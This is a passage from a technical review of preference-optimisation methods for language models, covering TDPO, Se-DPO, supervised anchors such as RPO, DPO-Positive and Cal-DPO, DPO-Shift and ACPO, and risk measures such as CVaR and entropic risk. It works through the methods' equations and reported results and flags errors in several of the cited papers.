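Later comparisons on stronger models have been less favourable to TDPO. *TGDPO* (2025), which introduces a method guided by a separate token-level reward, includes TDPO as a baseline on AlpacaEval 2, MT-Bench and Arena-Hard, a set of difficult user questions on which a judge model compares answers. It finds TDPO's performance "very close to that of DPO".

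*Token-weighted Direct Preference Optimization with Attention* (2026) reports suboptimal results for TDPO. Its authors informally inspected the answers that Llama 3 8B Instruct gave to Arena-Hard questions after training with each method. TDPO's answers contained more hallucinations than DPO's on mathematics and coding, and were more generic on technical writing. The authors did not determine the cause of these differences. Both papers propose competing methods, so their authors had little reason to tune TDPO carefully, but the two papers' results together make a large general advantage over DPO unlikely.

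One way to avoid strengthening the preference update is to move the penalty outside the sigmoid. The weight on the pair then stays at its DPO value, and D_w has no effect because it has a stop-gradient. *CHiP* (Fu, Huangfu and colleagues, 2025) uses the sequential KL in this position, with a weight of 0.1, as part of a larger method to reduce hallucinations in models that describe images. With the 7-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.6, 4.92% of responses contained hallucinated objects with the term and 6.08% without it.

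This is weak evidence for the penalty, because the benchmark has 300 test cases and the difference amounts to only three or four responses. A more serious problem is the sign of the second part of the term, which is printed as sg(β D_w) − β D_l. The method adds this term to a loss that training minimises, so training would increase the sequential KL on the dispreferred response. β D_l needs a plus sign to work as a penalty outside the sigmoid.

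### Varying the strength by token

TDPO uses the same β at every position, although a single wrong number can decide a preference and most filler words cannot. Zhao, Wang and Wu (2026), in *Se-DPO*, start from an objective in which each position i has its own coefficient β_i for the KL penalty. They define a token's credit as c_i = β/β_i, so a token with a weaker penalty has more credit. The loss replaces the margin with a weighted sum over tokens:

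L_Se-DPO = −log σ( Σ_i c_i r̂_i(y_w) − Σ_i c_i r̂_i(y_l) )

where r̂_i is β times the log-ratio of the token at position i. With every credit equal to 1, this is DPO.

The Se-DPO loss follows only loosely from its objective. As in TDPO, the normalising terms at each position do not cancel between the two responses. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge this in a footnote and drop the terms, calling the loss an approximation. The weights also seem to be inverted. Solving the objective for the token reward gives β_i times the log-ratio, plus the normalising term. β_i times the log-ratio equals r̂_i divided by c_i, but the loss multiplies r̂_i by c_i instead. If β is 0.1 and β_i is 0.05, the log-ratio has a weight of 0.05 in the derivation and 0.2 in the loss. It is therefore safer to regard Se-DPO as giving some tokens more weight in the margin than as relaxing the KL penalty on them.

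A separate argument supports giving more weight to some tokens. Suppose each r̂_i is a noisy estimate of a true token reward, and the noise is independent across positions. For a fixed amount of signal, the variance of the weighted total is smallest when each token's weight is proportional to the size of its true reward divided by the variance of its noise. Neither quantity is observable, so Zhao and colleagues use the size of r̂_i in place of the size of the true reward, and the entropy of the reference model's next-token distribution in place of the noise variance. In a test with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, this entropy had a rank correlation of 0.86 with the variance of r̂_i across later checkpoints. A tiny neural network learns to turn these two substitutes into credits, which are then scaled to average 1 in each response.

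The credits that Se-DPO assigns to tokens change throughout training. Zhao and colleagues found that only 33.6% of the tokens in the top fifth by credit early in training were also in the top fifth at the end. Se-DPO therefore recalculates credits at every step after an initial phase of ordinary DPO, which lasts about 4% of training. In a timing test, training with Se-DPO was 6.85% slower than with DPO.

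They trained three models on about 60,000 pairs for each setting. Each model generated five responses per prompt, and a reward model (ArmoRM or PairRM) chose the best and worst. The table shows the results for DPO, then Se-DPO. AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard results are win rates in per cent, and MT-Bench scores are out of 10.

| Model and reward model | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
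| Llama 3 8B, PairRM | 41.7 → 47.2 | 30.4 → 42.6 | 8.0 → 7.4 |
| Llama 3 8B, ArmoRM | 40.8 → 50.6 | 36.2 → 43.3 | 8.2 → 6.9 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, ArmoRM | 29.6 → 34.2 | 23.2 → 28.8 | 7.9 → 8.3 |
| Gemma 2 2B, ArmoRM | 40.8 → 44.4 | 26.4 → 29.6 | 8.0 → 7.9 |

Longer answers explain only part of the gain. For the 8B model with ArmoRM, the average length of AlpacaEval 2 answers grew from 1,837 to 2,215, but the length-controlled win rate also rose, from 38.2% to 47.4%. Updating the credits also mattered. With the credits frozen after the initial phase, the same model reached only 41.2% on AlpacaEval 2 and 38.3% on Arena-Hard.

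The fall in MT-Bench scores on the 8B model is harder to dismiss. In the PairRM setting, Se-DPO scored above 9 on writing, role-play, science and the humanities, but only 4.5 on reasoning, 4.6 on coding and 3.9 on mathematics. Zhao and colleagues attribute the lower average to the last three categories and leave the trade-off to future work.

The method is also sensitive to the length of the initial DPO phase. On the 3B model, the Arena-Hard win rate was 22.1% with no such phase, 28.8% when it took up 4% of training (the default), 22.8% at 20% and 25.2% at 50%. The results at 0% and 20% are below DPO's 23.2%. The win rate does not rise or fall steadily as the phase gets longer, which suggests that some of the improvement may come from run-to-run noise or from choosing the default on the same benchmark.

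## Keeping the preferred response from losing probability

TDPO2 limits drift on the dispreferred response but does not stop the preferred response from losing probability. Other methods address this more directly. Some add a term that raises the preferred response's probability, and others reduce the penalty on the dispreferred response, because that penalty can lower the probability of both.

The DPO margin is u = βℓ_w − βℓ_l, where ℓ_w and ℓ_l are the log-ratios of the preferred and dispreferred responses. The pull on a response is the rate at which the loss falls as that response's log-probability rises. DPO pulls the preferred response up with strength βσ(−u) and the dispreferred one down with the same strength.

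### Adding a supervised term

The simplest remedy is to continue supervised fine-tuning on the preferred response during preference training:

L = L_DPO − c · log π_θ(y_w|x)

The imitation term raises the gradient weight on the preferred response to βσ(−u) + c and leaves the weight on the dispreferred response unchanged. Because c is constant while DPO's weight shrinks as the margin u grows, imitation makes up a larger share of the weight on the preferred response at larger margins.

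In *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization*, Pang, Yuan and colleagues (2024) set c to α divided by the number of tokens in the preferred response, and chose α = 1 after trying values from 0.25 to 2. They sampled solutions to GSM8K grade-school maths problems from Llama 2 70B Chat and paired correct solutions with incorrect ones. One round of training raised accuracy from 55.6% to 73.1% with the supervised term, but only to 61.8% without it. The preferred solutions became more probable during training with the term and less probable without it. Fine-tuning on the preferred solutions first and then running plain DPO gave only 60.3%.

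Liu, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF*, call their version regularised preference optimisation (RPO) and use c = ηβ, with η = 0.005. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's technical report, gives a coefficient of 0.2 for Llama 3.

These coefficients are on different scales. With β = 0.1 and a preferred response of 100 tokens, DPO's initial pull on the preferred response is 0.05. Pang and colleagues' term adds 0.01, Llama 3's adds 0.002 if Meta also averaged over tokens, and RPO's adds 0.0005. As printed, the RPO term exceeds DPO's pull only at margins above 5.3.

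But imitation also raises the probability of similar responses, including dispreferred ones. When Pang and colleagues trained on the preferred solutions alone, the incorrect ones also gained probability, and accuracy reached only 65.2%. In the earlier numerical example of gradient entanglement, the preferred response gains probability if the ratio of its pull to the dispreferred one's exceeds 1.5, and both gain if the ratio exceeds 2.67. With α = 1 and 100 tokens, the ratio passes these values at margins of 1.39 and 2.75.

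Pang and colleagues also limit their claim to the setting they tested, where the pairs came mostly from the model itself and had checkable answers. They leave open whether the term is necessary for responses from other models or helpful for open-ended instructions.

### Why imitation might limit overoptimisation

Liu and colleagues derive the supervised term from a pessimistic objective. They look for a policy that does well even if an adversary chooses the reward. The adversary wants a reward r that fits the comparisons but makes the policy look poor beside a baseline response y_b:

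max over π, min over r of η · ( E[ r(x,y) − r(x,y_b) ] − β · KL( π ‖ π_ref ) ) + L(r)

Here y is a response sampled from the policy, and L(r) is the Bradley–Terry loss of r on the comparisons. If the data don't cover a response, the adversary can lower its reward without raising L(r) much, so the policy gains little by shifting probability to it.

Under regularity conditions on the set of possible rewards, the maximum and the minimum can change places without changing the solution. For a fixed r, the best policy is then π_r from the derivation of DPO, and its average reward minus the KL penalty is β log Z(x). Substituting the DPO formula for the reward of y_b gives

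−r(x,y_b) + β log Z(x) = −β log π_r(y_b|x) + β log π_ref(y_b|x)

The last term is constant. The other term, multiplied by η, is a supervised loss on the baseline response. If the baseline responses are the dataset's preferred responses, the objective becomes RPO.

Liu and colleagues prove that the resulting policy's shortfall in average true reward, relative to any policy the data cover, shrinks as 1/√n, where n is the number of pairs. Their proof relies on much the same assumptions as the guarantee for χPO.

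Their example has three responses, a, b and c, with true rewards of 1, 0.5 and 0. The reference model gives them probabilities of 0.45, 0.45 and 0.1, and the only comparison prefers a to b. DPO's loss is lowest when b has no probability, however the rest is split between a and c. An even split has an average reward of 0.5, which is worse than the reference model's 0.675. The supervised term moves all the probability to a, which is the best response, but it would have moved it all to b if the annotator had mislabelled the pair.

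In experiments on two models of about 7 billion parameters, RPO gave the preferred responses notably higher probabilities than DPO did, but the gains in quality were smaller. With GPT-4 as the judge, RPO won 56% of comparisons against DPO for the first model and 54% for the second, with a standard error of about 4 points on 150 prompts per model. Length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2 were 23.3% for RPO and 21.2% for DPO with the first model, and 15.5% and 15.4% with the second.

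### DPO-Positive and Cal-DPO

A supervised term keeps pulling even when the preferred response is already far more likely than it was at the start. DPO-Positive, which Pal, Karkhanis and colleagues proposed in *Smaug* (2024), acts only when that response falls below its reference probability:

L_DPOP = −log σ(z), where z = u − βλ · max(0, −ℓ_w)

If ℓ_w is positive, the loss and gradient are those of DPO. If ℓ_w is negative, the gradient pushes the preferred response's log-probability up with weight β(1 + λ)σ(−z) and the dispreferred one's down with weight βσ(−z). The penalty lowers z, which increases σ(−z) and so strengthens the push against the dispreferred response as well.

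DPO-Positive discourages the preferred response's probability from falling below its reference value but does not rule this out. The loss can still decrease if the dispreferred log-ratio falls more than 1 + λ times as fast as the preferred one. The method also does nothing to raise the probability of a preferred response that is already unlikely under the reference model.

Cal-DPO (Xiao, Yuan and colleagues, 2024) sets a target for each log-ratio. It adds two squared errors to the preference loss:

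( ℓ_w − 1/(2β) )² + ( ℓ_l + 1/(2β) )²

The implicit reward is β times the log-ratio, so the targets are rewards of +½ and −½, or log-ratios of +5 and −5 at β = 0.1. These log-ratios have the same DPO loss as the earlier pair, −2 and −12. Starting from −2 and −12, Cal-DPO's squared terms push each log-ratio up with a gradient of magnitude 14, compared with 0.027 for the DPO term. Because the squared terms raise both log-ratios equally, the difference between them stays the same, and so does the DPO loss.

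The drawback is that every pair has the same targets, whether the annotator's preference was strong or slight. Some targets are also impossible to reach. For example, if the reference model gives a response a probability of 0.5, its log-ratio can't exceed 0.69.

### One pair under three losses

The table compares DPO, DPO with Pang and colleagues' supervised term on a preferred response of 100 tokens, and DPO-Positive with λ = 5, a value chosen for illustration. All three use the earlier log-ratios of −2 and −12, with β = 0.1. The last two columns give the change in each log-probability per unit of learning rate, calculated from each method's pulls and the gradients in the entanglement example, where ‖g_w‖² = 1, ‖g_l‖² = 4 and g_w·g_l = 1.5.

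| Loss | Pull on y_w | Pull on y_l | Change in log π_θ(y_w) | Change in log π_θ(y_l) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | +0.027 | −0.027 | −0.013 | −0.067 |
| DPO with supervised term | +0.037 | −0.027 | −0.003 | −0.052 |
| DPO-Positive | +0.300 | −0.050 | +0.225 | +0.250 |

The supervised term slows the fall of the preferred response but does not quite stop it. DPO-Positive has z = 1 − 0.1 × 5 × 2 = 0, the same value as before training, so separating the pair this way does not reduce its loss. Its upward push on the preferred response is eleven times DPO's and reverses the fall. But the dispreferred response rises even faster in this example, so the gap narrows. Once the preferred response returns to its reference probability, the penalty disappears and ordinary DPO resumes, so training may hold the response near that level without raising it further.

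### Scaling down the dispreferred term

Yang and colleagues leave the preferred term alone and multiply the dispreferred one by a factor f between 0 and 1. Their method, DPO-Shift, has the loss

L_Shift = −log σ( βℓ_w − fβℓ_l )

The gradient weight on the dispreferred response is then f times the weight on the preferred one. After a small first step, the preferred response's log-probability is higher than after a DPO step by an amount proportional to (1 − f) g_w·g_l. The gap between the two responses' log-probabilities also differs from DPO's, by an amount proportional to (1 − f)(g_w·g_l − ‖g_l‖²), which is usually negative. Yang and colleagues therefore describe a trade-off between likelihood and margin. The result guarantees only that the preferred response has a higher probability than under DPO. In the entanglement example, it would still lose probability unless f were below 0.67.

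The factor also separates some policies that have the same DPO loss. With f = 0.9, log-ratios of −2 for the preferred response and −12 for the rejected one give 0.88 inside the sigmoid, while +5 and −5 give 0.95, so the loss is now lower for the policy that raised the preferred response's probability. With f above 1 the order reverses, and the policy can lower the loss by making both responses less likely. When Yang and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B with f = 1.05, it soon produced unreadable text.

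ACPO, which Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ACPO*, developed for models that process images and text, adjusts the factor during training. Write r_w = βℓ_w and r_l = βℓ_l for the implicit rewards. The method sets a target margin τ equal to δ times the combined length of the two responses, and computes

α = sg[ (r_w − τ)/r_l ], clipped to between 0.3 and 0.95

L_ACPO = −log σ( r_w − α r_l )

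When r_l is negative and the pair has not reached its target, α stays at 0.95 and the loss is the same as DPO-Shift's with f = 0.95. Once the pair passes its target, α shrinks, which weakens the relative pull on the dispreferred response.

Huang, Zhang and colleagues trained InternVL3 models on about 320,000 proprietary preference pairs, with β = 0.1. Under DPO, the preferred reward rose at first and then fell to about +2, while the dispreferred reward reached −25. Under ACPO, the two rewards settled near +10 and −20. At this β, a reward of +2 is a log-ratio of +20, so even after DPO the preferred responses were still far more likely than under the reference model. They had lost only part of an earlier gain, a milder problem than in other studies, where preferred responses became less likely than under the reference model.

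The larger, 14-billion-parameter model started with a score of 88.48 on POPE, a test for hallucinated objects. DPO lowered the score to 86.89, and ACPO raised it to 89.22. On instruction-following, the model scored 0.570 with ACPO and 0.500 with DPO.

The equations only partly explain these results. Whenever α is between its limits, r_w − α r_l equals τ, so the weight on the pair is σ(−τ). With δ = 0.1, the value in the experiments, a pair of 100-token responses has τ = 20 and a weight of about two in a billion. By the time α starts to shrink, such a pair has almost no gradient left to rebalance. The adjustment can matter for short answers, since a pair of 10-token responses has τ = 2 and a weight of 0.12. Yet DPO-Shift at 0.95 achieved only about half of ACPO's gain in preferred reward. The difference must come from short answers or from implementation details that the equations leave out.

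### Capabilities lost despite a supervised anchor

Holding the preferred responses steady does not protect everything else the model can do. Yuan (2026), in *The Alignment Tax Is Graded*, trained Qwen3.5-4B with LoRA on 549 synthetic pairs about company filings. The loss combined a length-normalised form of DPO, at β = 0.5, with a supervised term of weight 0.5. Most pairs contrasted a long analytical answer with a shortened one that lacked figures and dates, and the rest contrasted a correct tool call with a wrong one. Yuan tested three skills on 160 items each and averaged over eight training runs:

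| Task | Accuracy before (%) | Accuracy after (%) | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extraction: three fields from a passage | 97.50 | 96.95 | −0.55 |
| JSON: a structured tool call | 98.75 | 95.23 | −3.52 |
| Router: one of five category labels | 93.75 | 63.59 | −30.16 |

A test specified in advance counted a skill as preserved if the change was reliably within 5 points. Only extraction passed.

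The average margin reached about 7, and more than 96% of it came from the dispreferred responses, while the preferred reward stayed close to zero. A weak supervised term probably doesn't explain the damage. At the start of training, it pushed up the probability of the preferred response twice as strongly as DPO did, and on a pair with a margin of 7, about a thousand times as strongly.

Router accuracy had already dropped by 8.6 points after 20 of the 180 steps. When the margin reached 3, nearly 20% of the answers were invalid, often because the model invented labels in the right style. The share of invalid answers later fell to 11%, but the share of valid, incorrect labels kept rising, to 26%.

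Yuan suggests that a one-word label is harmed most because its format differs most from the long answers in the training pairs. With only three tasks, this is just a hypothesis. Neither the router task nor the extraction task appeared in the preference data, but at least half of the extraction items shared a company and filing section with a training pair, which may have helped preserve that skill.

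Yuan did not train a model without the supervised term, so the study cannot establish whether that term reduced the damage, had no effect or contributed to it. The study does show that the preferred response's reward can stay flat while there is a severe loss elsewhere.

### Whether a higher likelihood means better answers

All these methods assume that the preferred response should keep or gain probability. This assumption is open to objection because the annotator judged only that the response was better than one alternative. Raising its probability teaches the model its particular wording, including any flaws. Displacement, in which the preferred response loses probability, can therefore be benign.

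DPO-Shift provides some of the clearest evidence for the objection. Smaller values of f made the preferred responses more likely, but on Llama 3 8B the MT-Bench score was 6.118 at f = 0.5, compared with 6.738 at 0.9 and 6.513 for DPO. Three of the ten fixed values of f scored higher than DPO on this model, and none did on Qwen 2 7B. Yang and colleagues also measured perplexity on the preferred test responses, which is lower when the model assigns the text a higher probability. It was 4.475 at f = 0.95 and 18.996 for DPO, yet the MT-Bench score at f = 0.95 was slightly below DPO's for Llama and equal to it for Qwen.

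In a separate comparison, a judge model favoured DPO-Shift when f was close to 1. But the judge had the dataset's reference answer and instructions to reward closeness to it, which gives an advantage to a method that imitates preferred responses.

In Yuan's study, the drop in likelihood also predicted the loss in accuracy poorly. The log-probability of the correct answers fell by 1.04 per token on the JSON task and by 1.47 on the router task. The drop was 1.4 times as large on the router task, but the loss in accuracy was almost nine times as large.

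The evidence on the other side comes mainly from tasks with a right answer. Adding the supervised term raised DPO's accuracy on GSM8K by 11.3 points, and the refusal experiments showed what can happen when a safe response loses probability. Even for reasoning, preventing a fall in the preferred response's probability may not fully explain the gains. On MATH competition problems, the preferred solutions barely gained probability under plain DPO, and accuracy stayed at about 12%. Adding the supervised term raised it to 17.7%, but supervised training on the preferred solutions alone had already reached 16.8%, so most of the gain could come from imitating correct solutions. On GSM8K, the combination also beat supervised training alone by 7.9 points, which is better evidence that the two terms complement each other.

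## Choosing a risk measure and what it is applied to

Suppose a policy gives ten answers, nine with a reward of 1 and one with a reward of −9. Its mean reward is 0, the same as if every answer had a reward of 0. If two policies with these rewards are equally far from the reference model, the RLHF objective has the same value for both, even when the answer at −9 is dangerous medical advice. An anchor on the preferred responses may not help, because the dangerous answer need not resemble anything in the dataset. A risk measure separates the two policies by giving bad outcomes more weight.

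### CVaR and entropic risk on ten rewards

For rewards, the conditional value at risk at level α, written CVaR_α, is the average of the lowest fraction α of outcomes. In the example, the lowest 10% is the single reward of −9, so CVaR_0.1 is −9. The lowest 20% also includes one reward of 1, so CVaR_0.2 is −4. At α = 1, CVaR is the mean of all outcomes.

Entropic risk uses every outcome but weighs low rewards exponentially:

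Ent_κ(R) = −(1/κ) log E[ exp(−κR) ]

It approaches the mean as κ goes to 0 and the lowest reward as κ grows.

| α | CVaR | κ | Entropic risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | near 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | −1 | 0.1 | −0.59 |
| 0.2 | −4 | 0.5 | −4.51 |
| 0.1 | −9 | 1 | −6.70 |

For small κ, entropic risk is roughly the mean minus κ/2 times the variance. The variance here is 9, so the approximation gives −0.45 at κ = 0.1. The right κ, unlike the level α, depends on the scale of the rewards, because doubling all the rewards has the same effect on the weights as doubling κ.

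Papers differ in whether outcomes are rewards or costs, and in what the level α means. If outcomes are costs, the worst ones are the highest, so CVaR averages the upper tail. Applying the reward formula to costs would average the least harmful outcomes. Some papers use α for the fraction left out, so a level of 0.9 means the worst 10%. *Risk-Averse Fine-tuning of Large Language Models* (Chaudhary, Dinesha and colleagues, 2025) describes CVaR in terms of high costs in its introduction and low returns in its method. *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (Horwitz, Gonzales and colleagues, 2026) defines a risk measure by contradictory rules, under which the measure must not rise when every outcome improves but must rise by 1 when every outcome rises by 1.

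Tied rewards cause a further problem. A common definition of CVaR takes the mean of all outcomes at or below the α-quantile. At α = 0.2 the quantile in the example is 1, so this formula averages all ten rewards and gives 0 instead of −4. Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, print that definition but optimise a form that handles ties correctly:

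CVaR_α(R) = max over q of { q − (1/α) E[ max(q − R, 0) ] }

The best threshold q here is 1. The average shortfall below it is 0.1 × 10 = 1, so the result is 1 − 1/0.2 = −4.

### Risk aversion as robustness

Both measures are also ordinary means under a distorted distribution. Imagine an adversary who changes the probabilities of the outcomes to make the mean reward as low as possible. CVaR limits how much more likely the adversary can make any outcome:

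CVaR_α(R) = min over w of E[wR], with 0 ≤ w ≤ 1/α and E[w] = 1

At α = 0.2, the adversary can multiply a probability by at most five. This raises the bad answer's probability to 0.5, so the mean is 0.5 × (−9) + 0.5 × 1 = −4. For rewards, the adversary's weights must minimise the mean. *A Distributional Approach to Uncertainty-Aware Preference Alignment Using Offline Demonstrations* (Xu, Yue and colleagues, 2025) prints a maximum over these weights, which would select the best outcomes.

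Entropic risk sets no limit on the distortion but charges for it by KL divergence:

Ent_κ(R) = min over Q of { E_Q[R] + (1/κ) KL( Q ‖ P ) }

Here P is the original distribution and Q is the distorted one. At κ = 0.5, the adversary raises the probability of the bad answer from 10% to 94%. The mean under Q is −8.43 and the penalty is 3.92, which add up to the −4.51 in the table.

DPO's derivation solves the same problem with the opposite sign. The policy takes the place of Q and is chosen to maximise expected reward minus a KL penalty against the reference model. The maximum, β log Z(x), is an entropic measure of the reference model's rewards that gives more weight to high rewards.

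The adversary's reweighting can represent a change in how often users send each prompt. A policy's mean reward stays at or above its CVaR at α = 0.1 over prompts as long as no prompt becomes more than ten times as common as it was in training. This guarantee doesn't cover kinds of request that never occur in the training data, because the adversary can't give them any weight, however small α is.

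### One total or a risk at every step

A static risk measure is applied once, to the total reward of a response. A nested measure is applied at every step, working backwards from the last. Suppose policy A writes two tokens, each of which independently earns 0 or 1 with equal probability, while policy B always earns a total of 0.3.

The total for A is 0, 1 or 2, with probabilities of 25%, 50% and 25%. Its static CVaR at α = 0.5 is the average of the worst half of these outcomes, which is equal parts zeros and ones, so it is 0.5. The nested measure first takes the worst half of the second token's outcomes, which is 0 whatever came before, and then the worst half of the first token's outcomes, which is also 0. A therefore scores higher than B under the static measure (0.5 to 0.3) but lower under the nested measure (0 to 0.3).

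Nested CVaR is more cautious than static CVaR because the adversary can change the probabilities again at every token. Even at α = 0.9, the adversary could make a particular 100-token response up to (1/0.9)¹⁰⁰, or about 38,000, times as likely. With entropic risk, the static and nested versions give the same value for a sum of rewards, provided κ is fixed and there is no discounting. For A at κ = 1, that value is 0.76.

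Under static CVaR, the best next step can depend on how much reward the policy has already collected, so the policy has to remember it. Xu and colleagues track this by adding a moving threshold to the state. For policy A, the threshold starts at 1 and falls to 0 if the first token earns 1, after which no shortfall is possible. They choose CVaR partly for its time consistency, meaning that later steps should not overturn an earlier ranking. Static CVaR lacks this property, and the threshold compensates for this. When a language model receives its whole reward at the end of a response, a static measure depends only on that final score. Ra-DPO and RSA apply nested measures to token-level divergence.

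### Rewards of sampled responses

Chaudhary and colleagues apply CVaR to RLHF in a method called RA-RLHF. In each iteration, the policy generates a batch of responses to different prompts, a reward model scores them, and PPO updates the policy on only the lowest-scoring ones. The objective is the usual RLHF objective, averaged over those responses.

Training begins with the full batch because starting with only the worst responses would leave the policy with few successes to learn from. The selected share then shrinks steadily to α.

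In the main experiment, GPT-2 had to continue film reviews positively. On the most negative prompts, the average sentiment score was −0.44 for RA-RLHF and −1.16 for ordinary RLHF. The standard deviations over three seeds were 0.51 and 0.37, so the gap is only about twice its standard error. RA-RLHF's gains on two toxicity datasets were smaller but steadier, with non-toxicity scores of 2.06 against 1.69 and 2.83 against 2.56.

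These scores average the answers to difficult prompts, not the worst answers to each prompt. RA-RLHF also mixes the two in training, because it selects low-scoring answers from the batch whether the low score comes from a difficult prompt or an unlucky sample. If one prompt always earned 1 and another always earned −1, averaging the CVaR of each prompt would give 0, while a pooled CVaR at α = 0.5 would be −1.

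RA-RLHF reduced fluency, with perplexity on positive human-written reviews rising from 44.3 under RLHF to 47.4. Lowering α from 0.4 to 0.2 raised perplexity from 46.3 to 48.6, but also raised the average reward over 5,000 samples from 1.57 to 1.76. Risk aversion should not improve the average reward if ordinary RLHF has already maximised it. The experiment does not compare the methods at equal divergence from the reference model, so RA-RLHF may simply have moved further from it.

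RA-RLHF needs a new policy for every α. Liu, Wu and colleagues train one policy that takes α as an input:

max E over α and x of CVaR_α( G(x,y) ), where G(x,y) = r(x,y) − β log( π(y|x,α)/π_ref(y|x) )

A small network turns α into a mixture of five sets of attention parameters, which adds about 1% to the size of a 70-million-parameter model. A second network predicts the threshold q. Training used α = 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9, and testing used levels in between. The table gives average scores over the worst 20% and worst 80% of outcomes, where higher is better. The IMDb score is the probability of positive sentiment, and the Safe-RLHF score is the negative of a harmfulness cost.

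| Policy | IMDb, worst 20% | IMDb, worst 80% | Safe-RLHF, worst 20% | Safe-RLHF, worst 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RA-RLHF trained at α = 0.1 | 0.66 | 0.79 | 8.48 | 9.14 |
| RA-RLHF trained at α = 0.9 | 0.29 | 0.89 | 5.57 | 8.74 |
| One policy conditioned on α | 0.67 | 0.90 | 8.54 | 9.19 |

On IMDb, training for the extreme tail improved results there by 0.37 and worsened them nearer the average by 0.10, though the loss is uncertain because the standard deviations over five seeds were about 0.25. On Safe-RLHF, the most cautious policy did better at both levels, so the expected trade-off did not appear.

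The trade-off might be weak because of the objective itself. At the optimal policy from the derivation of DPO, G equals β log Z(x) for every response to a prompt, so its CVaR is the same at every α. No other policy can have a higher average G, so none can have a higher CVaR either. With a fully flexible model and perfect training, every α would therefore lead to the ordinary RLHF policy. Putting the KL penalty inside the risk measure removes the preference for caution that α is supposed to control. RA-RLHF partly avoids this because it ranks responses by their raw reward. Liu, Wu and colleagues find that tail behaviour changes smoothly with the α they give their model, so its training had not reached the common optimum. Applying CVaR to the reward alone and subtracting the KL penalty afterwards would let α change the ideal policy as well.

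### Uncertainty about the reward

A response can also have an uncertain reward because annotators compared it only a few times. The supervised term in regularised preference optimisation came from an adversary who exploits this kind of ignorance. Xu and colleagues model it directly in UA-PbRL. They represent each response's chance of beating an average one by a Beta distribution, which becomes narrower as comparisons accumulate. A reward model learns a distribution over rewards from this, and the policy maximises the CVaR of the total:

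max over π of CVaR_α( Σ_t γ^t R_t ), with each reward R_t drawn from the learned distribution

where γ discounts later rewards.

Most of their tests involve simulated robots that can take a short route through a risky region or a longer, safer one. An ablation that replaced CVaR with the mean isolates the effect of the risk measure:

| Task | Objective | Mean reward | Mean of the worst 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
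| Ant | Mean | −1,768 | −2,635 |
| Ant | CVaR | −1,896 | −2,215 |
| Swimmer | Mean | −2,575 | −4,070 |
| Swimmer | CVaR | −2,913 | −3,498 |

In the ant task, the CVaR policy gave up 128 points of average reward to gain 420 in the tail, and in the swimmer task it gave up 338 to gain 572. These results do not isolate uncertainty about rewards, because noise also disturbs the robots' movement in the risky region, so the tail contains real accidents as well as poorly known rewards.

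Xu and colleagues also fine-tuned TinyLlama 1.1B and Llama 3 8B on safety preferences and used GPT-4o to compare answers to 280 prompts from 14 categories of harm. They report fewer harmful answers than with ordinary RLHF. They attribute this to harmful text being rare in the dataset, which makes its reward uncertain. A method that works this way would not protect against a harmful style that is common in the data and overrated by annotators.

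A simpler approach uses the variance of the estimated reward. In *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025), the optimal policy favours responses with a high ratio of reward to variance. The paper proves that, under a suitably matched constraint, this lowers the chance of doing worse than the reference policy. In simulations, the policy's returns varied less than those of the ordinary method, and the advantage was larger when the rewards were more variable.

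### Several rewards for one response

A response may receive separate scores for accuracy, safety and format. Averaging them lets a high score on one criterion make up for failure on another. Montero, Jurczyk and Dhingra (2026), in *RVPO*, replace the average with entropic risk across the M scores:

A = −(1/k) log[ (1/M) Σ_j exp(−kZ_j) ]

Each Z_j is a score standardised across the responses sampled for the same prompt, and A determines how strongly training reinforces the response. Although the scores are all known, the formula treats the criteria as if one of them were drawn at random.

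A response with scores of 0, 0 and 0 and one with scores of 1, 1 and −2 both average 0. At k = 1, the second has a value of −1.0. The criterion scored −2 receives 91% of the weight, so improving it raises the value far more than improving the other two.

Montero and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 models on medical questions with 5 to 17 criteria each and tested them on HealthBench. With the 14-billion-parameter model, RVPO's best checkpoint scored 0.254 on average over five seeds, against 0.207 for GDPO, a method that averages standardised scores. By the end of training, RVPO scored 0.217 and GDPO 0.042. RVPO's advantage at the best checkpoint is less convincing against other baselines, since using only the lowest score reached 0.243 and using a single overall grade from the judge reached 0.242. RVPO's main benefit in these runs was losing less performance late in training.

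In single runs with the 7-billion-parameter model, accuracy, completeness and context awareness improved, while communication quality and instruction-following declined. Results depended heavily on k. A schedule that raised k from 0.5 to 2 ended at 0.204, but one that raised it from 1 to 2 ended at 0. The authors chose the schedule on the medical benchmark, without separate development data.

A low score may also reflect a faulty judge. Randomising half of the labels for one criterion raised its weight to 1.19 times an equal share under RVPO and to 2.10 times under the pure minimum. HealthBench scores showed no detectable loss, but the test covered only random errors on a 3-billion-parameter model. A judge with a consistent bias could do more damage.

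### The preference data

Distributionally robust DPO treats the dataset as one draw from several plausible ones. Its general objective is

min over θ, max over Q near P of E_Q[ −log σ(u) ]

where P is the observed distribution of pairs. This is risk aversion applied to the loss, so the bad tail is the upper one. *Robust LLM Alignment via Distributionally Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) measures nearness by Wasserstein distance or by KL. Its practical KL version weights each pair in proportion to exp(loss/τ), which concentrates training on the pairs the policy gets most wrong. The aim is to keep performance from collapsing when users' preferences differ from the annotators'.

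*Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models* (2024) also uses the word "robust", but its method, Dr. DPO, weights the pairs in the opposite direction:

L = −β′ log E[ exp( log σ(u)/β′ ) ]

The formula gives more weight to pairs with a low loss. For two pairs with margins of 1 and −3, and with τ = β′ = 1, the first method gives the pair with the margin of −3 94% of the weight, and Dr. DPO gives it 6%. If an annotator mislabelled that pair, it should get less weight. If the pair records what a minority of users want, Dr. DPO gives less weight to the preferences of the people whom the other method is meant to protect. Both cases can produce the same loss, so the choice depends on whether mislabelled pairs or minority preferences are more likely in the data.

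Weighting whole groups takes less guesswork when the groups have labels. Horwitz and colleagues tested group weighting on safety data by giving more weight to the severity levels on which the model did worst. It did better than risk-neutral baselines on the severe prompts, but in head-to-head comparisons it scored a few points below their own method, which applies risk to the opponent.

### Opponents in a preference game

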